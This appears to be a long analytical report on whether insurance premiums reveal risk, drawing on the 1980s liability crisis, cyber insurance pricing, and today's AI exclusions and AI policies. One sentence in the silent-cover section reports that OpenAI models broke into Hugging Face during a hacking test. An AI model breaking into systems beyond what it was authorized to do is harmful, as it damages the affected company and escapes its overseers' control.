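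The insurers who sold those old policies had no more reason to charge for PFAS than for asbestos. Today's insurers know about the danger, and many exclude it. In 2023 the organization that drafts standard wording for American liability policies introduced optional PFAS exclusions. These protect insurers from repeating their asbestos losses on new policies but, like any refusal to sell, don't reveal how large insurers think the risk is.

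## The United States liability insurance crisis of 1984 to 1986

The losses at Lloyd's also hurt American customers who had nothing to do with asbestos. According to a file from the Alaska Legislature, Lloyd's severely restricted the reinsurance it sold to American insurers because of its continuing losses in North America. Those insurers then had to sell fewer policies, and by the spring of 1985 some customers couldn't buy liability cover at any price.

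In July 1985 the Southern California Rapid Transit District, a public bus operator in Los Angeles, almost had to take all 2,500 of its buses off the road because it had no insurance. Its annual premium rose from $67,000 to $3.2 million, a 48-fold increase, according to Time's *Insurance Shock*. The premium for a company that sold beer at Detroit's baseball stadium rose from $50,000 in 1983 to $1 million. The risks of running buses and selling beer had not increased that much, so the old premiums may have been far too low, the new ones far too high, or both.

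### How much prices rose

The most extreme cases made the news, so Congress asked its audit office, GAO, to find out what ordinary buyers had paid. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) reports a survey of 250 large organizations, of which 54% replied, and 200 small businesses, of which 30% replied. The table shows how much the large organizations' premiums rose from 1985 to 1986.

| Type of cover | Median increase | Mean increase |
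|---|---|---|
| General liability, first layer | 54% | 162% |
| Commercial vehicles, first layer | 43% | 82% |
| Directors' and officers' liability, first layer | 43% | 273% |
| General liability, higher layers | 214% | 343% |

The means are higher because a few organizations had very large increases. For small businesses, the median increase for general liability was only 14%. Most buyers still found cover, and the large organizations' insurance costs rose from 0.3% to 0.6% of their revenue or budget.

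Some groups did much worse. The Alaska file lists day-care centers, municipalities, nurse-midwives, toxic waste sites and truckers among those who struggled to find cover. *Liability-Insurance Crisis Deepening* (Bridgman, 1986) reports that an insurance representative told a meeting of mayors that municipalities were "sitting ducks". Hartford, Connecticut, paid 20% more in premiums for $4 million of liability cover, down from $31 million (Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled*). Most of the change was in the amount of cover, which the city's premium alone does not show.

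### The market for pollution cover

Pollution insurance came closest to disappearing. In the early 1970s American insurers began excluding gradual pollution from standard liability policies, and London insurers developed separate policies for it. Congress then tried to create a market through two laws, passed in 1976 and 1980. Companies that handled hazardous chemicals would have to show they could pay for the damage, and those that failed a financial test would have to buy insurance. For gradual pollution, waste sites needed $3 million of cover per incident and $6 million a year. The proposals for compulsory AI insurance rely on the same idea.

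Pollution insurance seemed to work at first. Katzman (1987), in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, counts at least a dozen insurers selling it by 1983, and a pool of more than 40 others reinsuring them. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers had withdrawn and about eight insurers worldwide still sold it. Most covered small sites such as gas stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered chemical plants. By the summer of 1986, a single insurer offered cover for gradual pollution. Congress had to postpone the insurance requirement twice.

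The physical danger can't have changed much in three years. These were claims-made policies, so much of the risk came from chemicals that companies had released long before. But the legal danger had grown, because courts increasingly held one company liable for waste that several had dumped, and made insurers pay for cleaning up their customers' own land. Estimates of the national cleanup bill ran from $100 billion to $200 billion, while American property and liability insurers had $48 billion of capital.

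The early prices had also been too low, with 1983 premiums equal to about a third of the claims that insurers eventually expected to pay. Katzman suggests two reasons why insurers left the market instead of tripling their prices. First, when the odds are unclear, insurers want much more than the expected loss, but customers tend to offer less than the expected loss. Second, if every firm pays a price based on the industry average, the cleaner firms drop out as the price rises, which leaves the insurer with worse risks and forces another increase.

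An estimate of the risk based on pollution insurance premiums would therefore have been too low by a factor of three in 1983, and by 1986 there were almost no premiums to base an estimate on.

### The underwriting cycle

The mid-1980s crisis was an extreme case of what insurers call the underwriting cycle, in which liability cover is cheap for several years, then suddenly becomes expensive and scarce, then becomes cheap again. Winter (1991) wrote in *The Liability Insurance Market* that the swings seemed to be getting larger and that they had increasingly affected liability insurance since the 1960s.

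In the usual explanation, heavy claims use up insurers' capital. Suppose insurers have $10 billion of capital in total and hold $100 million behind each $100 million policy, so they can sell 100 policies. After $3 billion of unexpected losses, they can sell only 70. If new investors don't replace the lost capital, the price rises until 30 customers give up or decide to bear the risk themselves. Insurers earn unusually high profits on the remaining 70 policies and keep the money, which slowly rebuilds their capital. Once they can sell 100 policies again, they compete for customers and prices fall.

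This only works if insurers are slow to raise new capital. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, find that insurers do issue more shares and debt when their capital is low, but raise little compared with what they have lost. They mostly wait for future profits to rebuild their capital. Investors don't seem unusually hostile to new share issues by insurers, since share prices fall less when insurers issue shares than when industrial companies do.

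The economist Jeremy Stein points out that raising money quickly can't be the only cost. If holding money were free, an insurer could keep a reserve large enough that it never had to raise more after a disaster. He thinks insurers don't do this because the interest is taxed and because shareholders hesitate to leave managers in charge of billions of dollars that the business doesn't need from day to day.

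### Explanations for the crisis

Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, tested the capital explanation on data from 1949 to 1990. When insurers had little capital, the gap between their prices and their costs other than capital widened, and their capital then grew, as the theory predicts. Her study of four kinds of insurance, *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (1994), also found that unexpected drops in capital raised prices and profits. However, Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, note that Winter's own results for the early and mid-1980s don't match the theory's predictions.

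Falling interest rates explain part of the increase. Insurers invest premiums until they pay claims, which takes five years or more on average for product liability. If an insurer expects to pay $1 million in five years, it needs $567,000 today at an interest rate of 12%, but $713,000 at 7%. The yield on five-year Treasury notes fell by roughly that much from 1984 to 1986. This fall justifies a premium increase of about 26%, which is half the median increase for the first layer of general liability and a small part of the 214% increase for higher layers.

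Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, also consider the insurer's risk of bankruptcy. A policy is worth less if the insurer may be unable to pay claims, so in their model safer insurers charge more for the same risk. This effect alone would make premiums fall after heavy losses, because the losses weaken insurers. It may be more useful for explaining why cover was so cheap before the crisis.

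Insurers mostly blamed the courts, and expected claims had indeed gone up. Harrington and Danzon find that the industry made large upward revisions, years later, to its first forecasts of general liability claims for the early 1980s. On the revised figures, premiums for 1983 and 1984 didn't cover claims and operating expenses. But after adjusting for interest rates, premiums fell faster than the first forecasts in the early 1980s and rose faster than them in 1985 and 1986.

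Consumer advocates suspected collusion, and Robert Hunter of the National Insurance Consumer Organization called the episode "a manufactured crisis". Collusion doesn't fit the pollution market very well, because insurers who were fixing prices would have gained more by charging high prices than by leaving. The crisis ended quickly. In January 1987, Gattuso wrote in *The Liability Insurance Crisis* that the issue, which had been on front pages half a year earlier, seemed to have vanished. Dozens of states had passed laws limiting lawsuits by then, according to *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*, so a real fall in expected claims may have helped end it.

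Each of these explanations accounts for only part of the crisis, and they are compatible with one another. Bad forecasts and a price war left insurers short of capital just as interest rates fell and courts became less predictable.

### Insurers with little to lose

Harrington and Danzon also considered two reasons why some insurers had charged so little. An inexperienced insurer might underestimate the claims and suffer the winner's curse. An insurer with little to lose might also undercharge on purpose, because if the claims ruined it, state guaranty funds would pay many of its customers and its owners would lose only what they had invested.

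"Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets" (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) had no direct data on prices, so it looked for insurers that grew quickly from 1980 to 1982 and later had to raise their loss forecasts. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers generally grew faster and raised their forecasts more, which fits the suspicion that weak companies used reinsurance to hide underpriced policies and rapid growth. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, generally grew more slowly and had smaller revisions. Inexperienced insurers didn't show the same combination of fast growth and large upward revisions, so the evidence favored deliberate undercharging over the winner's curse, in which the insurers that most underestimate losses win the most business.

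An insurer close to bankruptcy won't bear all the losses from its mistakes, so its low price may reflect its finances more than its customers' risk. Trout's proposal to admit only insurers with strong credit ratings would therefore make premiums a better estimate of risk, as well as protect victims.

### What hurricanes did to the price of other cover

The best evidence that a shortage of capital can raise prices by itself comes from catastrophe reinsurance. A hurricane reduces reinsurers' capital and can also change their expectations of future losses. In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell separate these two effects by looking at contracts that carry little hurricane risk but depend on the same capital.

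They used 489 contracts that 37 insurers bought between 1970 and 1994. To estimate the expected loss on each contract, they simulated 1,250 years of earthquakes, fires, hurricanes and storms, and calculated what the contract would have paid. They defined the price as the premium divided by this expected loss.

A $10 billion catastrophe raised reinsurance prices by 19% to 40% over the next year, depending on the measure of each insurer's exposure, and cut the amount of reinsurance that insurers bought by 5% to 16%. An insurer's exposure to the disaster made little difference to its price increase. With the measure that gave 19%, the price would have risen only about 4% more for an insurer with all of its region's business than for one with none. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the insurers least exposed to hurricanes had the largest price increases. By 1993 the average price was five to seven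 times its historical level.

Stein objects that the exposure estimates are rough. If the study misjudges which insurers face hurricanes, it will understate the effect of new information about hurricanes and overstate the effect of lost capital. He would have liked to see how an earthquake affected the prices of insurers with no Californian business. But he doubts that measurement error could explain results this strong, and the insurers' experience after Andrew is hard to explain otherwise.

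Liability insurance doesn't allow such a clean test, because the same event can reduce insurers' capital and give them a good reason to expect more claims. Insurers learn nothing about earthquakes from a hurricane, but they might learn something from a surprising verdict against an asbestos company about how courts will treat chemical companies, hospitals and AI developers.

### The same risk at a higher price

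The premium formula, P = (pL + kC) / (1 − e), shows how much a capital shortage can distort an estimate of risk. Suppose a customer buys two $100 million layers of cover. The lower layer has a 10% chance per year of paying in full, and the higher layer has a 0.5% chance. The insurer holds $100 million of capital behind each layer and spends 30% of its premiums on expenses. After a bad year, the extra return that investors demand on that capital, k, rises from 2% to 8%, while the chances of a claim stay the same.

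| | Lower layer | Higher layer |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a full payout | 10% | 0.5% |
| Premium when k is 2% | $17.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Premium when k is 8% | $25.7 million | $12.1 million |
| Increase | 50% | 240% |
| Implied chance if an outsider still assumes 2% | 16% | 6.5% |

An outsider who missed the change in k would conclude that the chance of a catastrophe had risen 13-fold, although nothing about the customer had changed.

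The two increases are close to the medians in GAO's survey, which were 54% for the first layer of general liability and 214% for the higher layers. This match doesn't prove that capital caused the surveyed increases, because the 8% is invented and because insurers who feared a few very large jury awards would also have raised prices most for the high layers.

### Comparing firms in the same year

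Comparing the premiums of two firms that buy the same cover in the same year avoids much of this problem. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% chance of using up a $100 million policy and another has a 1.5% chance. When k is 2%, they pay $3.6 million and $5 million. When k is 8%, they pay $12.1 million and $13.6 million. The difference is about $1.4 million both times. Subtracting 30% for expenses leaves $1 million, or 1% of the limit, which equals the difference between their chances of using up the policy.

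The ratio between the premiums is less reliable. The riskier developer pays 40% more in the first case but only 12% more in the second, so it would seem to have become safer relative to its rival even though neither had changed.

This method works only if insurers can tell the two developers apart and hold the same capital against each. In 1985 many insurers didn't try to distinguish between customers. Time reported that even firms that had never been sued had difficulty getting cover if their industry was in trouble. The method also doesn't measure the risk that all developers share, which may be most of the total risk.

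One could track that shared risk over time by comparing AI premiums with prices for a danger that hasn't changed, as Froot and O'Connell did with hurricanes and earthquakes. If AI cover became more expensive while earthquake cover became cheaper, insurers would probably have changed their minds about AI. Cyber insurance is more like AI insurance, but its own prices have swung widely.

Correcting for the cycle matters less for a long-run average of prices than for a single year's prices. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul studied about 250 catastrophe bonds and found an average price of 2.69 times the expected loss, or 2.33 times after adjusting for the cycle (StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*). Anyone estimating AI risk from premiums won't have decades of prices to average, at least at first.

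Premiums for frontier AI risk will also depend on when insurers quote. In January 2026 reinsurers cut their prices for property catastrophes after several profitable years, while American liability insurers were still raising theirs, partly because they expected larger jury awards. Catastrophe cover for a frontier AI developer belongs to both markets, because it pays legal claims but its losses could be as large as those on a hurricane policy. The low end of the range that insurers mentioned to Trout was a premium of 6% of the policy limit, which leaves 4.2% after expenses. If the insurer holds capital equal to the full limit, the implied chance of a full payout is 2.2% a year when investors want an extra 2% return on that capital, and 0.2% when they want an extra 4%.

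## Cyber insurance and the limits of what insurers can see

Cyber insurance covers a company's losses from events such as hacking, data theft and software failure. It is the existing market closest to insurance for frontier AI. The technology keeps changing, attackers adapt to new defenses, and most companies rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so one flaw can hit thousands of policyholders at once. But cyber insurers pay many small claims every year, so unlike reactor insurers they soon find out if they are charging too little.

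The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and companies wanted insurance for the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to discuss expanding the market. Officials expected insurers to work out which defenses prevented attacks and to charge less to companies that used them. If that had happened, a company's premium would be a good guide to its security.

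### From the application form to the premium

Many American insurers have to file their pricing formulas with state regulators. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected more than 180 of these filings, from 2007 to 2017, to find out how insurers price cyber risk. Applicants for cyber insurance first fill in a form about the data they hold, their past incidents, their security budget and who can get into their systems.

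For small businesses, the answers may not affect the price at all. One insurer assumed a 0.2% annual chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It kept 35% of the premium as margin and charged everyone $153. This is the premium formula given at the start, without the charge for capital.

For larger companies, the insurer sets a base rate according to the company's size and multiplies it by a series of factors. The table shows the premium for $5 million of cover for a hospital with $200 million of assets, using example factors from Romanosky and colleagues. The factors may not all come from the same insurer, so the result is only an illustration.

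| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for $1 million of cover | | $7,000 |
| Raise the limit to $5 million | 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Medical industry | 1.20 | $25,091 |
| Answers about the written security policy | 0.80 to 1.20 | $20,073 to $30,109 |

The last step depends on whether the hospital has a written security policy and reviews it every year. The worst answers raise the premium to at most 1.5 times what it would be with the best answers. A hospital can also have an excellent written policy and terrible security. Size affects the premium more, since the base rate rises from $5,000 for the smallest companies to $45,000 for the largest.

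Insurers had little evidence for any of these numbers. One said in its filing that it set its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors". Another estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of claims against fiduciaries, who manage other people's money. A third took its limit factors from its insurance for professional mistakes, so its prices for high limits reflected the size of professional negligence claims rather than the size of losses from cyber attacks. Reactor insurers did something similar in the 1950s, when they priced every layer of coverage as a fixed percentage of the first.

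Insurers who copy one another's prices also don't provide independent estimates. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told a government advisory council that insurers still didn't know which security measures reduce risk the most. He suggested comparing policyholders' application forms with their later claims to find out.

### Working backward from 6,828 prices

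In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (2021), Woods, Moore and Simpson tried to infer insurers' expectations from the filed formulas. Their paper is the most thorough attempt so far to do for cyber attacks what Denenberg and Wood did for reactors. They found 131 filings in California and kept 26 price lists, leaving out flat rates, policies for single industries and extra layers on top of other policies. They then calculated what each insurer would charge an imaginary retailer with revenue of $50 million for every combination it offered of limit and deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays first). This gave them 6,828 prices.

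A policy with a deductible works like a layer, so its expected payout can be calculated from a curve showing how likely losses of different sizes are. For each insurer, Woods and colleagues chose a family of curves and had a computer adjust the parameters to reduce the average difference between the expected payouts and the filed prices across all the listed policies. They did this with six families of curves, selected the best fit for each insurer, and averaged the 26 resulting curves. They called the average the "County Fair" distribution, after Francis Galton's finding that the average of a crowd's guesses at a fair was a good estimate of the weight of an ox.

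They concluded that the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year.

The second figure isn't credible. It is about 60 times the average base premium in the sample, which was $7,211, and a single insurer accounts for more than half of it. The published probabilities for that insurer's curve imply a 36% chance that a retailer with $50 million of revenue will lose more than $10 billion in a year. The insurer sold no policy with a limit above $5 million. The curve also can't fit the insurer's prices, because at those odds a $1 million policy would cost about $360,000 a year in claims, and the highest base premium in the sample was $21,084. Something probably went wrong in the fitting. Woods and colleagues warn that this curve accounts for 99.2% of the losses above $100 million, and that anything above an insurer's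 highest limit is extrapolation.

The 2.3% estimate is more reliable because it concerns losses of a size that insurers covered, and the strange curve barely affects it. But it is too high, since the method treats the whole premium as expected claims. If claims take 40% to 60% of premiums, the usual target, the chance falls to between 0.9% and 1.4%.

It is also an average of very different opinions. Base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, partly because the policies differed. No single family of curves fitted every insurer, so the insurers seem to have disagreed about how common very large losses are. These are also list prices, which underwriters can often raise or lower by 25% at their discretion.

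Prices for the highest limits look the least informative. In 2017 one insurer began offering $1 billion of cover for 56 times its price for $1 million. If the first million cost the average of $7,211, the full billion would cost about $404 per million, well under half the minimum the reactor pools charged in 1973. That price seems too low to include a serious charge for catastrophes or for the capital to pay for them.

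### What insurers learn from an attack

Insurers mostly can't learn which companies are risky by investigating claims, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). The study draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators.

After an attack, the victim usually hires a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. This gives the victim a better chance of keeping the findings secret if customers sue, because courts protect communications made for legal advice. Lawyers often forbid investigators to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. Insurers almost never receive anything in writing. Instead, the lawyer answers their factual questions by phone, often inaccurately. One interviewee described lawyers who wouldn't let the insurer photograph the slides they presented.

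Insurers accept this partly because they also pay if the customer loses a lawsuit, so a leaked report could cost them money. They also worry that customers would switch insurers if they insisted on a report. Some wouldn't know how to use a technical report. One underwriter, whose company had lost heavily on ransomware in 2020, said the company had rebuilt its pricing from the underwriter's own understanding "and not from real data".

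This was beginning to change when Schwarcz and colleagues did their interviews. One insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report, though it wasn't yet pushing customers to accept the policy.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers would repeat all this with AI. Most cyber insurers base their prices on a company's revenue and industry because they can't measure its security. Their forms ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), but a company can truthfully answer yes and still have forgotten to protect some old accounts. An AI model is harder to assess than an ordinary computer network, and experts agree even less about how to make it safe. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that the victim of an attack may never find out whether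 the attacker used AI. However, Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may well learn to price harms that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

### Right on average, wrong about each firm

Trout replies that cyber insurers have done well overall. In 2017, the malicious program WannaCry caused $60 million in insured losses and another, NotPetya, caused $3 billion. The industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Even among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggested that premiums barely moved.

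NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks. Cyber insurers came through it comfortably in part because property insurers, who had mostly not charged for cyber attacks, paid for much of the damage. Romanosky and colleagues put American cyber premiums at about $2 billion a year in this period, so a loss ratio of 32.4% means claims of roughly $650 million from all causes. Other insurers must therefore have covered most of the $3 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

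Still, the total claims on cyber policies have usually been close to what insurers planned for, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may be enough to keep insurers solvent. They disagree with Trout mainly about whether insurance makes companies safer. Trout points out that insurers can demand specific safeguards even if they can't price them. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Trout adds that insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. A premium based on a company's size also still rises as the company does more business, which discourages excessive activity, though not carelessness.

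An insurer can price a market correctly while knowing almost nothing about the individual firms in it. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of a full claim each year, and half are careless and have a 3% chance. Expected claims are $20 million. If the insurer charges every company $40,000, it meets its target loss ratio of 50%. Someone who knew the loss ratio could estimate from the premium that each company has a 2% chance of a claim. That is the correct average for the group, but it is double the true figure for a careful company and two thirds of the true figure for a careless one.

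The insurer would never find the mistake in its own accounts. A rival that could tell the two kinds of company apart might offer the careful ones a policy for $30,000 and take them all. The first insurer would be left with the careless half, and its loss ratio would rise to 75%. So competition corrects this kind of error only if at least one insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones, and if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about the questionnaires, often no insurer can.

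Requiring a safeguard helps by reducing the risk itself. If multi-factor authentication brought the careless companies down to a 1% risk, the same price would be fair for everybody. Outsiders would also learn something from whether a company could get cover, but neither cover nor price would distinguish among the companies that met the requirement.

Good averages are less useful for frontier AI because there are so few developers. The insurer with 1,000 customers gets about 20 claims a year and soon notices if its average is wrong. An insurer covering five developers, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe a year, would wait 20 years on average for its first claim. Trout is more hopeful about pricing AI risk because experts can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves. But an insurer can test a developer's unreleased models only if the developer allows it.

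### Ransomware and the pandemic

The worst years for cyber insurers were 2020 and 2021. According to American regulators' figures, the loss ratio rose from about 45% in 2019 to 67% in 2020 and stayed high the next year. The main cause was ransomware, which attackers use to lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout blames these losses on the pandemic, when employees suddenly worked from home on badly protected systems and criminals exploited people's fear and confusion. He therefore counts the losses as a failure to foresee the effects of a pandemic, and still considers insurers' record on cyber risk itself to be good. In support, he notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels.

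The pandemic may well have made cyber insurers' losses worse, but it can't have started the rise. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the first lockdowns. The loss ratio had already risen by about 12 percentage points between 2017 and 2019, and it rose by another 22 points in 2020.

The recovery also doesn't show that the pandemic caused the losses. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) expects much of the move to online business and remote work to last, leaving companies more vulnerable to attack. If that move had caused the losses, the losses should have lasted too. Higher prices are a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. If claims stay the same and premiums double, a loss ratio of 67% falls to about 33%. American premiums for standalone cyber policies reached about $8 billion in 2023, several times the total before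 the pandemic. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, attributes most of the recent growth to higher rates. Insurers also started to require better security.

Insurers seem to have missed a change in criminals' methods, which is a cyber risk by any definition. They had known about ransomware for years, so the mistake also counts against Trout's view that insurers price known dangers well. But the error was fairly small. The loss ratio roughly doubled between 2017 and 2020, so a forecast based on 2017 claims would have been about half the actual figure. The asbestos forecasts of 1982 were much further off, and cyber insurers corrected their prices within about two years.

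They could do so because claims kept coming in. By January 2026 Trout could again describe the industry's total losses as well controlled and the business as profitable. Prices had also fallen, and the broker Aon called the market buyer-friendly in a 2025 report. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) call cyber insurance a thriving business and predict that AI insurance will develop similarly. They may be right about ordinary AI accidents, where there are many customers and frequent claims.

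### War, infrastructure and the largest attacks

Loss ratios are a poor guide to catastrophes, because the worst ones haven't happened and many policies wouldn't pay for them. Gen Re, a reinsurer, notes that nobody can observe how often a shared platform or widely used AI model fails on a huge scale if such a failure has never happened. According to CyberCube, American cyber insurers had about $20 billion of capital in 2023, enough to cover a 1-in-250-year loss by its model's estimate. Trout lists a 2023 estimate from the insurer Coalition that puts a 1-in-250-year American cyber catastrophe at $30 billion. The two figures may not cover the same policies, but the gap between them is larger than all the cyber premiums collected that year.

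Insurers have long excluded war from their policies, and NotPetya made them reconsider the wording. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, calling it a warlike act. New Jersey courts sided with Merck because the exclusion had been written with conventional warfare in mind, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

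Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure that the customer doesn't control, such as the power grid, telephone networks or the internet backbone. In a 2015 scenario that Trout cites, a cyber attack on the American power grid costs the economy about $1 trillion over five years. No cyber premium could reflect a loss of that size, because the insurers' capital would cover only about a fiftieth of it.

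To price a policy with a war exclusion, the insurer has to estimate how often a government will be behind an attack and whether anyone will be able to prove it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance per year of a devastating attack, and half of such attacks come from governments. If the insurer could always prove who was responsible, it would expect to pay in 0.5% of years. If it could prove it only half the time, it would expect to pay in 0.75%. The premium would therefore depend on how often attackers can be identified, even if the danger to the company stayed the same. Some insurers and investors do cover very large cyber losses through catastrophe bonds, but ordinary premiums are a poor guide to how likely such losses are.

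### False answers on the form

A policy may also pay nothing because the customer gave false answers when applying. In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators and for remote access. A ransomware attack hit the company the following month, and Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall.

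In *Travelers v. International Control Services*, filed that July, the insurer asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. When a policy is rescinded, the insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims. International Control Services agreed to the rescission within weeks, so the court never had to decide whether the answers were false.

The threat of rescission gives applicants a good reason to be honest, since a false answer can leave them without cover when they most need it. This may make an insurance application more trustworthy than a voluntary safety report, but it also gives the insurer less reason to check the answers. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim if it uses multi-factor authentication and a 3% chance if it doesn't. An insurer that believed it could always detect a false answer after an attack,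 and cancel the policy, would expect to pay $10,000 a year to a company that truthfully said it used multi-factor authentication and nothing to one that lied. It could safely charge both of them the price for a 1% risk.

The insurer would then charge the company that lied a third of the correct premium, because it based the price on the company described on the form. An AI developer that overstated its safeguards could get a low premium in the same way, and outsiders might take that premium as confirmation that the safeguards worked.

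## AI insurance policies and exclusions on the market today

Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and a few are selling separate cover for it, much as they once did with hacking. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, thinks this is happening faster with AI than it did with hacking.

### The new exclusions

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35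 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

The clauses define generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that this definition treats a chatbot that waits for the next question the same as an agent that plans and acts for hours. In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

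Some insurers have adopted broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's clause excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slips on a shop's wet floor and her lawyer mentions that the shop used AI to schedule its cleaners, the insurer could refuse to pay. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that such broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

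It is harder to find out how many policies contain these exclusions. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gregory Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use one. State regulators have approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. But an insurer with approval may never use the clause. AIG filed for one and says it has no current plans to apply it. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard clauses told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

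Competition slows insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reported in June that softening liability insurance prices were making insurers reluctant to exclude AI, presumably because customers could switch to another insurer.

Allen also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, showing whether eight kinds of business policy cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 are covered. These counts make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk and would not expect, for example, its employment insurance to cover patent infringement.

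### Losses hidden in older policies

A liability policy that doesn't mention AI generally covers harm done with AI, just as older policies covered asbestos and terrorism. Insurers call this silent cover. Lyons gives the example of a factory that uses an AI vision system to inspect its products. If the system is badly calibrated, it can approve a whole defective production run and cause thousands of identical claims, where a human inspector might have missed one bad unit. Unless the insurer asks how the factory inspects its products, the premium stays the same when the factory switches to AI.

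A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, led the paper and sells explicit cover, so it benefits if insurers find the figure alarming. The paper also reports that almost half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed think their customers manage AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey report mature governance of AI agents. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

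Silent cover may also fail when a customer needs it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media platforms were addictive. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If "user" means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

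Ordinary business premiums today therefore include almost no visible charge for AI risk, just as they included almost none for terrorism before 2001. Unlike insurers then, many of today's insurers have considered the risk and still don't charge for it.

### What insurers sell

The first dedicated AI policies are small, and they differ in what makes them pay.

| Seller | Typical buyer | What the policy pays for |
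|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A company relying on one particular AI tool | The tool's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target |
| Armilla | A company that builds or uses AI products | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulation |
| Testudo | A medium or large company using generative AI | Lawsuits over the company's AI, if the claim arrives during the policy period |
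| AIUC | A company that builds or uses AI agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | Losses the agents cause |
| AXA XL | A company developing or deploying its own generative model | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act |

Munich Re has sold its AI policy, aiSure, since 2018. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the tools it covers, which screens mortgages. Suppose a tool made errors in 1.5% of 10,000 test cases, and the insurer guaranteed an error rate of no more than 2% on the next 10,000. If the new cases resembled the test cases, chance alone would raise the error rate above 2% in well under 1% of policies. Most of the expected loss must therefore come from the possibility that the new cases will be different, a possibility the tests don't measure.

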